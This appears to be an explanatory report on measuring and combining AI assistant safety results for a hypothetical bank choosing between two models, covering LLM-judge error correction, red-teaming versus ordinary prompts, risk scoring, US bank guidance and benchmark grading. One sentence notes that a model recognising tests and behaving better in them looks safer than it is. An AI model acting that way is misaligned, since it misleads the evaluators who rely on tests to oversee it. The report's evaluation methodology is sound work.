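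Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make these corrections. In one example Kaur examines, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and it did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. The failure rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users, is therefore missing. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

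### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Another problem with the investment results is that the language model that marked them makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The bank estimates both from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people have also marked.

The judge's flags include real violations that it catches and acceptable answers that it flags by mistake:

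flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since then to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. If the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, A's true rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 3.4%, and B's is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1.1%.

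| Per 1,000 investment answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 34 | 11 |
| Real violations that the judge flags | 31 | 10 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge flags | 19 | 20 |
| All flags | 50 | 30 |

Two-thirds of B's flags are false alarms. A looks less than twice as bad as B in the raw figures, but it is three times as bad after correcting for false alarms.

A supplier's claim that its judge "agrees with people 98% of the time" would not help the bank make this correction. If 1.1% of answers break the criterion, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 98.9% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

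The corrected rates are uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of human-marked answers. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the sampling of test prompts. If the bank's calibration set contains 100 violations and 200 acceptable answers, their formula puts A's rate between 0.2% and 5.9%, and B's between 0 and 3.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all the test answers are acceptable and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. With 2,000 acceptable answers in the calibration set, the top of B's interval would fall to 2.7%.

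For rare violations, human marking alone may be better than using a judge. Lee and colleagues compare using human marking to calibrate a judge, which then marks an unlimited number of answers, with using the same amount to mark a random sample of the model's answers directly. By their condition, direct marking is better than using the bank's judge whenever the true violation rate is below about 2.9%. B is below that and A is slightly above it. On a benchmark of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested beat direct marking, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did beat direct marking.

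Larger studies already use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs marked by humans, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs, and resampled whole papers to account for similarity between comments on the same paper.

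### When the correction breaks down

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. The judge then flags violations and acceptable answers at the same rate, so its flags contain no information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires that the judge flag violations at a higher rate than acceptable answers. A judge that barely meets this requirement is still of little use, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies every error in the other figures.

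The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If the judge had flagged only 1.5% of B's answers, the estimated rate would be −0.6%. This can happen because of sampling error or because the judge's specificity is higher on B's answers than on the calibration set. Reporting the rate as zero without an interval would hide the problem.

A less visible failure occurs when the bank uses one calibration set for both models. Lee and colleagues show that the share of violations may differ between the calibration set and the test, so the bank can fill its calibration set with violations that would be rare in use. But they assume that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose A's replies are long and cautious, and the judge wrongly flags 4% of the acceptable ones instead of 2%. A's corrected rate would then be 1.2%, practically the same as B's, and the apparent difference between the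 models would come from the judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which one LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order and a correction made the error larger. On biology questions from a standard test, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with one calibration set shared by both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge was poor at marking Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Calibrating on each model's own answers gave the right order but overstated Gemma's lead, at 13 to 15 points.

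Checking the judge beforehand would have revealed the problem in biology. In mathematics, the same checks looked acceptable, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost tied. The models are small and the task was marking exam answers, so the errors may differ in size for a conduct policy, but the same mechanism applies. The bank should calibrate separately on A's and B's answers and report sensitivity and specificity for each, with intervals. If these are poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

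### Attack prompts and ordinary use

A test measures the failure rate only for the kind of prompt in its sample, even if the sample is huge and marked without error. Kaur states formally that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. For example, a model might fail only on a type of question that customers ask constantly but the testers never asked.

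Kaur also compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the attack prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but about 0.06 against the real queries. The attack prompts therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

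The bank needs both kinds of prompt. For ordinary use, it can take a random sample of past conversations between customers and human staff, remove the personal details and put the customers' questions to the model. The share of bad answers estimates the rate the bank can expect in ordinary use. For attacks, testers try to make the model fail. Their success rate depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the model, so a 20% success rate does not mean that 20% of customers will receive investment advice.

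For investment advice, averaging the two failure rates would be reasonable if the bank knew how many customers try to trick the assistant. If 1% of relevant conversations were attacks, and the assistant failed in 20% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.2%. The average is much less useful for privacy, because a thief who finds a prompt that works can keep using it. The bank needs to know whether such a prompt exists and how much effort it takes to find.

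A failed attack is also harder to count than a passed test. If an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, not 100. How much that trial proves depends on how well the attack separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's invented figures, if a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. The bank could check that its attack works by first trying it on a system that it has deliberately made leaky. Even then, a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them will look safer than it is.

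### One prompt, many answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get an acceptable answer one time and a violation the next. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work at the Spanish financial firms BBVA and VidaCaixa, propose a way to measure this variation. They send one prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, group answers that mean the same thing, and record the share in each group. Then they change the prompt and measure how far the shares move. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, so 0 means the shares stayed the same and 1 means the two prompts produced no groups in common.

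In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a borrower's income and debts, together with the rules for rating risk. The correct rating was "medium". They did 100 runs for each of five wordings at three levels of randomness. The results depended strongly on the wording, and asking the model to review the borrower's debt ratio did not improve them. With one wording, the model sometimes began its answer with "High risk" and then corrected itself. Those answers were wrong if the researchers counted only the first line, but the model was right every time if they counted the whole answer. A bank whose software read only the first line would have to count those answers as errors.

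In their other experiment, they asked for the best music album ever. At the two higher randomness settings, a user's earlier remark that he disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon* cut that album's share of answers from over 80% to 4%. When the dislike and the question came in a single message, the album never appeared in 300 runs. An instruction's position can therefore change a violation rate, so the bank should test the assistant with its instructions exactly where the live system will put them.

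A tester can use the method to find which prompts produce unstable answers, and whether a detail such as the customer's age changes the advice. It is a poor way to find rare failures. With the dislike in a separate message, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that rare outcomes may go unseen. Repetition also reduces the number of different questions a tester can ask. If the bank can collect 1,000 answers and wants a rate across its customers, it will learn more from asking 1,000 different questions than from asking 10 questions 100 times each.

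### Statistical certificates and the braking example

*Bounding the Black Box* takes a more ambitious approach to rare failures. To check a system against the authority's limit, δ, for input changes within the range ε, the developer uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first for networks that sort images into categories. It works in four steps:

1. Take an image and make, say, 1,000 random changes to it, none larger than ε.
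2. For each changed image, record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a chosen limit.

In their example, the scores averaged about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.60 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 96% of random changes would score below it. Because RoMA takes near misses into account, it can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the sample. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this from one image to a whole category. It averages the scores of many images and bounds the error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample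 average is likely to be from the true average.

In the braking example from *Bounding the Black Box*, the network must recognise pedestrians. The acceptable failure probability is one in a billion per hour of operation, a figure from aviation. The paper divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The developer would run gRoMA on images of pedestrians and pass the system if the upper bound on its failure probability was within the limit. The paper calls this a proof of concept, and it reports no measured failure rates for a real brake.

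The example relies on assumptions that a working certificate would have to justify. RoMA needs the bell curve, but fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images in the original study produced one before the transformation. Even after the transformation, the tool returned "Fail" instead of a score for 10% to 20% of images. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and 1,000 samples give no direct evidence of the curve's shape that far out. The published test of gRoMA used 100 images per category and allowed an error of 5%, which is 50 million times the braking target.

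Both tools also assume that changes to the input are random, so neither covers a deliberate attack. gRoMA skips any image that the network already gets wrong, so an automatic brake could earn an excellent score while failing to recognise some pedestrians. In gRoMA's published test, the network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet every category scored above 99.5% for robustness.

RoMA is also harder to apply to general-purpose language models. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts it to language models, but only for tasks such as labelling a sentence positive or negative, where the model gives each label a confidence score. The bank's assistant writes free text, so there is no second-place label to measure. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence. "Has my salary arrived?" and "Has his salary arrived?" differ by one word, but the assistant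 should answer the first and refuse the second. When researchers introduced random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact answer in the two cases that *Bounding the Black Box* reports, but its formal guarantee does not apply without the bell curve.

The bank can still use the two-stage procedure if it replaces RoMA with plain counting. It would fix an acceptable failure rate before testing, describe the population of prompts, draw independent prompts from it and have people mark the answers. The bound for zero failures doesn't require confidence scores or a normal distribution. If A's 1,000 privacy prompts were drawn this way, "below 0.3%, at 95% confidence" is already a statistical certificate for that population.

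## From violation rate to risk: severity, exposure and use

Once corrected for the judge's mistakes, the test results favour model A on customers' data and model B on investment advice. To choose between them, the bank must work out how much harm each kind of failure would do in a year of actual use. Premise 3 is that the bank has done this correctly.

The bank should distinguish a violation rate from a capability, a hazard and a risk. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as drawing up a plausible investment portfolio. A *hazard* is anything that could lead to harm, such as a connection that lets the assistant look up every customer's account. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety standards, and contrasts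 it with the one in ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes. The safety definition suits the bank better, because under the broader one it could offset leaked data with savings on staff.

A capability is weak evidence of risk. A model that knows a great deal about finance may give financial advice less often than one that knows little. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that frontier developers' safety frameworks set limits on capabilities, which are a source of risk rather than risk itself. They cite a formula from other researchers in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows from the misuse. Even a capability that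 certainly exists may carry little risk if the other two probabilities are small.

### Rate × exposure × severity

The basic risk score multiplies three numbers for each criterion and adds up the results:

risk score = Σ (violation rate × exposure × severity weight).

Murray and colleagues' own method has the same structure. They multiply the frequency of the event that starts a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain occurs and by the size of the resulting harm.

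Suppose the bank has 2,000,000 conversations a year, of which 10,000 involve another customer's data and 40,000 invite investment advice. An advice violation has a weight of 1.

| Per year, on the best estimates | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures of another customer's data | 0 | 80 |
| Advice violations | 1,364 | 455 |
| Risk score if a disclosure has a weight of 20 | 1,364 | 2,055 |
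| Risk score if a disclosure has a weight of 5 | 1,364 | 855 |

A has 909 more advice violations than B but 80 fewer disclosures, so A is safer only if a disclosure is more than about 11 times (909 / 80) as bad as an advice violation. The bank may find it easier to decide whether a disclosure is above or below that threshold than to agree on an exact weight.

Exposure has to count the same situations as the violation rate. The 0.8% rate for B is a share of privacy prompts, so the bank multiplies it by the 10,000 conversations that raise privacy. Multiplying it by all 2,000,000 conversations would give 16,000 disclosures a year, which is 200 times the correct number.

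### What the severity weight has to cover

A violation does not always cause harm. A customer who receives improper advice loses money only if she follows it and ends up worse off than she would have been without it. Murray and colleagues estimate each step between trigger and harm separately. The bank's formula has no separate terms for the steps after a violation, so its severity weight has to account for all of them.

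Suppose the bank estimates that one customer in ten follows the advice, and that those who do lose £500 on average. Each advice violation then costs customers an average of £50. If one disclosure in 50 leads to a fraud of £20,000, each disclosure costs customers an average of £400, which gives it a weight of 8. If the bank also counts the £600 it spends investigating each disclosure and notifying the people concerned, a disclosure costs £1,000 and has a weight of 20.

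B has the lower score at a weight of 8, with 1,095 against A's 1,364, but A has the lower score at a weight of 20. The models and test results are the same in both cases, and only the bank's view of whose losses count has changed. The bank can find out what an investigation costs, but it can't settle by measurement whether its own expenses should be added to its customers' losses.

Breaking a weight into steps like these makes each estimate easier to check. However, Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed chain of events will miss some routes to harm that an expert making one overall estimate might have allowed for. The bank's chain, for example, covers fraud but leaves out embarrassment, family disputes and stalking.

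An average can also hide the worst cases. Most disclosures might do almost no damage, but one might reveal a customer's new address to a violent former partner. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. The bank could estimate the chance of at least one disclosure this severe in a year and report it beside the score, or make disclosure a knock-out criterion.

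### How firm the ranking is

The zero disclosures in A's column are only the best estimate. At the upper bound of 0.299%, A would make about 30 disclosures a year, which at a weight of 20 would raise its score from 1,364 to 1,962, just below B's 2,055. If near-duplicate privacy prompts raised the bound to 1.0%, A could make 100 disclosures a year and score 3,364. B's disclosure rate is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.35% to 1.6%. That means 35 to 160 disclosures a year and a score between 1,155 and 3,655, even if its advice figure is exact.

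The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the wide intervals on the advice figures suggest. As long as the judge raises false alarms equally often with both models, an error in the estimate of that rate shifts both scores by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes.

The bank also has to estimate exposure. Suppose it reads 2,000 past conversations with human staff and finds ten that touch on another customer's data. That scales up to 10,000 a year, with a 95% interval of about 5,000 to 18,000. If the true number were 5,000, B would make only 40 disclosures and would have the lower score, 1,255 against 1,364, even with a weight of 20. Reading a few thousand more past conversations might therefore help the bank more than running another thousand tests.

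Finally, the formula treats exposure and violation rate as unrelated, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for data thieves. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar simplification in their cyberattack models, which ignore that more people will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. If a prompt that makes B leak spreads online, more people will ask for other customers' data. The figure of 80 disclosures would then be too low, perhaps by a wide margin.

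### The same model at two banks

Suppose a second bank has a large share-dealing business. It has as many conversations about other customers' data as the first bank, but 400,000 a year that invite investment advice. It tests the same two models, gets the same violation rates and also gives a disclosure a weight of 20. A now scores 13,636 and B scores 6,145, so the second bank should prefer B, although the first preferred A. The second bank should prefer A only if it gave a disclosure a weight above about 114, ten times the first bank's threshold. A supplier therefore could not advertise one risk score for its model that was right for both banks.

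US bank regulators have accepted this point for models in general. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance behind the validation practice that Piorkowski and colleagues described. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies write that "a similar model at two different banking organizations may present different risks". They use five terms to explain why:

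- *Inherent risk* comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its inputs.
- *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank might measure it by the size of the portfolio that the model affects. This differs from exposure in the risk score, which counts situations.
- *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Meeting a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than a use with no such role.
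- *Materiality* combines exposure and purpose, and determines how much oversight the model needs.
- *Effective challenge* is critical analysis by experts who have the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

Inherent risk corresponds loosely to the violation rate, and materiality to exposure and severity. The agencies give no formula for combining the two. They warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Their definition of model risk covers "adverse financial consequences", which is narrower than the harm in the bank's conduct policy. For example, a customer might suffer badly if her family learned of her debts from the assistant, even if nobody lost money.

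The new guidance is also looser than the old. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, notes that SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

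SR 26-2 does not cover the invented bank's assistant, because a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk practices. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but should have replaced it. It predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests such systems and who challenges the results.

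Supervisors have since begun to do so. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report in June that regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The OCC (2026) has also produced a framework for its examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework lists customer service among the uses, and includes extensions to model risk management and an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

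When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to follow it with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In late September, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) still described recent federal guidance as stopping short of binding rules. For now, a US bank has to devise its own conversion from violation rate to risk, and should expect an examiner to ask about it.

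### When staff work with the model

Risk also depends on how the people using a model check its output. Suppose the bank has model A draft replies for its staff, who check each draft before sending it. If they catch 90% of the advice violations, about 136 a year reach customers instead of 1,364. If they come to trust the drafts and catch only half, 682 reach customers. The risk is then five times as high, but a test of the model alone would show no change.

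Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined this problem using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They compared two consumer lending tools, a conventional statistical model that scores applicants' risk and a language-model copilot that helps human underwriters decide on loans. For each response to a problem with one of these tools, they assessed whether the framework fitted the system as people actually used it. Full "structural fit" required that the tool's purpose was clear, that its actual use still matched its intended use, and that the sources of risk and the means of correcting them lay within the part of the organisation being governed. All 60 responses for the scoring model showed full fit, compared with 33 of 60 for the copilot.

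No lender took part in the study. GPT-5.5 wrote all 120 responses, playing one of four roles, from senior executive to the owner of the system, and facing one of three difficult situations, such as staff relying too heavily on the tool. A language model then scored the responses against a rubric. Each group of 60 came from only 12 prompts, with five responses to each, so the statistical tests provide little evidence about other situations. The rubric's definition of fit also draws attention to problems of reliance and documentation, which are built into the copilot scenario. Simons and Broniatowski call the study a stress test and its scoring diagnostic, and they want to repeat it with real teams.

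The simulation is weak evidence for the size of the gap, but it shows where a plan for controlling risk can fail. When use of the copilot had drifted from its intended purpose, 16 of the 20 responses showed full fit, yet none convincingly explained how the risk would fall. The simulated staff could describe the drift but had no workable way to correct it. The bank would need to measure how many of its own copilot's bad drafts staff actually catch, and decide who can change the workflow if that number falls.

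### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating rates and weights. The matrix is a table with frequency ratings along one side, severity ratings along the other, and a priority in each cell. Often the ratings run from 1 to 5 and the priority is their product.

Suppose the bank scores frequency as 1 for fewer than ten violations a year and adds a point for each tenfold increase, up to 5 for 10,000 or more. Its staff rate the severity of a disclosure as 4 and of an advice violation as 2, and the two scores are multiplied. B's 80 disclosures then score 2 × 4 = 8, and A's 1,364 advice violations score 4 × 2 = 8. A model with 9,000 advice violations would also score 8, while one with 100 disclosures would score 12. But if a disclosure is 20 times as bad as an advice violation, 100 disclosures are equivalent to only 2,000 advice violations, so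 the matrix gives the smaller risk the higher priority.

The ratings are *ordinal*, which means they show order but not how far apart the levels are. The staff who chose 4 and 2 meant only that a disclosure was worse, but multiplying the ratings treated it as twice as bad. Adding the ratings would be better where each step on a scale means a tenfold increase, but only if each step in severity did too.

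Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these faults mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, as in the bank's case, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

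*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, says they remain popular because they are simple, their traffic-light colours are easy to understand, and people can fill them in with little or no data. Regulators also accept them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to express a risk as a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Coarse categories are defensible for deciding which of a bank's 200 AI systems to examine first, which is roughly what the regulators' tiers are for, but they are a poor way to choose between A and B. For that choice, the bank already has better numbers than the matrix can use.

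### Estimates with ranges instead of ratings

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Murray and colleagues answer that each estimate should be a range, and that a wrong number is at least easier to detect than a wrong adjective. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage does not change, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove.

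Their method starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a small company with ransomware. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value falls in that range. The experts discuss their answers, then estimate again. A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer, draws a value from each distribution and calculates the total harm. It repeats the draws and the calculation many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range of totals.

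Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on only one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because they had ignored that value.

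For the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In a few scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow, symmetrical ranges, which cut off the rare high values in the original estimates and so lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

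That is a sensible warning. The wider field has no consensus on the best current methods either, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. They explain that nuclear engineers can usually list in advance how a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

The bank has an easier task because it is estimating failures that its own policy describes, in one system, and can measure violation rates and exposure directly. It needs expert judgement mainly for severity, the kind of quantity on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the importance of a recent, well-publicised failure, so a compliance officer who has just handled a data leak may not be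 the best person to set the severity weight alone.

Ranges matter here because a most likely value can differ from an average. Suppose an expert says that a disclosure is most likely ten times as bad as an advice violation, but could be anywhere from twice to 60 times as bad. Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the bank treats the expert's extremes as fixed limits, the average weight is (2 + 40 + 60) / 6, or 17. B has the lower score at the most likely weight of 10, but A has the lower score at 17. The average is the right figure for expected harm because it accounts for the chance that disclosures are very bad.

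The bank can also run the simulation on its own figures, keeping exposure fixed, treating its tests as independent and drawing plausible violation rates for both models from the test results. With a weight of 20, A has the lower score in about 82% of draws, but with a weight of 5, B does in about 88%. Suppose half of the bank's experts favour 20 and half favour 5. Averaging their answers gives a weight of 12.5, at which A looks slightly safer, with a score of 1,364 against B's 1,455. But if each draw uses the weight of one expert chosen at random, as Murray and colleagues do to preserve disagreement, A has the lower score only about 47% of the time. Even if more testing showed that the bank's estimated violation rates were exactly right, that figure would only move to 50%, because the experts would still disagree about how bad a disclosure is.

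## Combining results into one score

The bank now has violation rates, exposures and severity weights for two models, and must make one decision about each model. Premise 4 is that combining the results does not hide an unacceptable failure. Whether this premise holds depends on the rule used to combine them, because a different kind of failure can pass under each rule.

### Four rules and what each permits

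The risk score in the previous section is a *weighted sum*, so a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another, and the weights determine by how much. If a disclosure has a weight of 5, model B could make 181 disclosures a year and still have a slightly lower risk score than model A, because of its large advantage on investment advice. A bank might accept that kind of trade-off between two sorts of careless wording, but it would be unlikely to give up customers' privacy for better handling of investment advice.

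A knock-out criterion rules out any model that fails it, however well the model scores on other criteria. It cannot rank the models that pass, because a narrow pass counts the same as an easy one.

Another rule judges each model by its *worst single result*. This also stops good results from offsetting bad ones, but it ignores every result except the worst. With a disclosure weight of 20, A's worst result is its 1,364 points for advice. A model with the same points for advice and another 1,300 for disclosures would tie with A, although it would do almost twice as much harm. The bank also has to put all the results on a common scale before it can tell which is worst.

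The last rule gives a *grade relative to reference models*. It permits any failure, however serious, that the reference models commit about as often.

The five rows below use the same test results for A and B.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, disclosure weight of 20 | 1,364 | 2,055 | A |
| Weighted sum, disclosure weight of 5 | 1,364 | 855 | B |
| Worst single result, disclosure weight of 20 | 1,364 | 1,600 | A |
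| Violations in all 2,000 test answers, relative to a reference model's 1% | 1.7 times | 0.95 times | B |
| Knock-out for any confirmed disclosure | Passes | Rejected | A |

The fourth row pools the privacy and investment answers, which implicitly weights them in two ways. Pooling counts a disclosure as no worse than an advice violation, and it gives the two subjects equal frequency, although the bank expects four times as many conversations about investments as about privacy.

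### IBM's Usage Governance Advisor

*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney et al., 2024) describes an IBM Research prototype that uses three of these rules together. A developer enters a system's intended use, such as assessing patients' symptoms through a chatbot. A language model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire, links the answers to risks and rates each risk's severity as high, medium or low. The program then selects relevant benchmarks and recommends the candidate model with the lowest total risk.

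Benchmarks report results in different units, so the program first converts each result to 1 if the model did better than the average of a set of reference models, 0 if it was average and −1 if it did worse. The customer's policy supplies a weight for each risk, and the weighted average is the model's score, where higher is better. The program also scores facts such as the licence, giving 1 for known and acceptable, 0 for not known and −1 for known and unacceptable. It uses these facts to filter the list of models, so a good benchmark result cannot make up for a forbidden licence. The customer has to decide whether to accept a model when a fact is not known.

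The conversion to 1, 0 or −1 is the weak point. Model A gives improper investment advice in 3.4% of relevant conversations. If the reference models average 4%, A scores +1. If newer models then bring the average down to 2%, A scores −1, although it still gives bad advice at the same rate. The conversion also discards how far a model is from the average. Against an average of 4%, models with rates of 3.9% and 0.1% might both score +1, since Daly and colleagues do not specify how close to the average a model must be to score 0.

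Suppose the bank gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and advice a weight of 0.4. The scores then depend on which reference models it picks.

| Reference average for privacy | Reference average for advice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5% | 2% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1% | 4% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 1% | 2% | +0.2 | +1.0 |

With the same models, tests and weights, the bank can get a clear win for A, a tie or a clear win for B. In the last two rows B has a perfect score but would still disclose customers' data about 80 times a year. A bank could use such a score to shortlist models on the market, but could not tell from it whether any of them was safe enough.

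Daly and colleagues tested the prototype's questionnaire and its program for extracting facts from technical documents, but they did not test whether the combined score identifies safer models. Members of the team later developed the steps before scoring in the *AI Risk Atlas* and *LITMUS*, but neither replaces the 2024 scoring rule, which is best read as an early design.

### AILuminate's grades

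AILuminate is a family of public benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry association. Its safety benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice. The grading scale that MLCommons currently publishes is mostly relative:

- *Excellent*: no more than about 0.1% of responses are violations.
- *Very Good*: less than half as many violations as the reference system.
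- *Good*: between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many.
- *Fair*: more than 1.5 times as many.
- *Poor*: more than three times as many.

*AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, explains how MLCommons sets the reference. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores, overall and for each hazard. At least two such models therefore always earn Good or better. The reference will become stricter as small open models improve, which the designers intend.

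Model A's rate of 3.4% would earn a Good if the reference rate were 4% (0.85 times the reference), but a Fair if it were 2% (1.7 times the reference). AILuminate's five grades keep more information than IBM's three numbers, and the limit for Excellent is fixed. Every other grade can change when the reference rate does, even if the model stays the same. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade indicates a risk as low as the reference's or lower, "not that it is risk free".

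In MLCommons' published results, which are for older models, Google's Gemma 2 9b earned Very Good in English and Good in French, while Mistral Large with a filter on its output earned the reverse. The grades alone don't show whether Gemma commits more violations in French or is compared with a stricter reference in that language.

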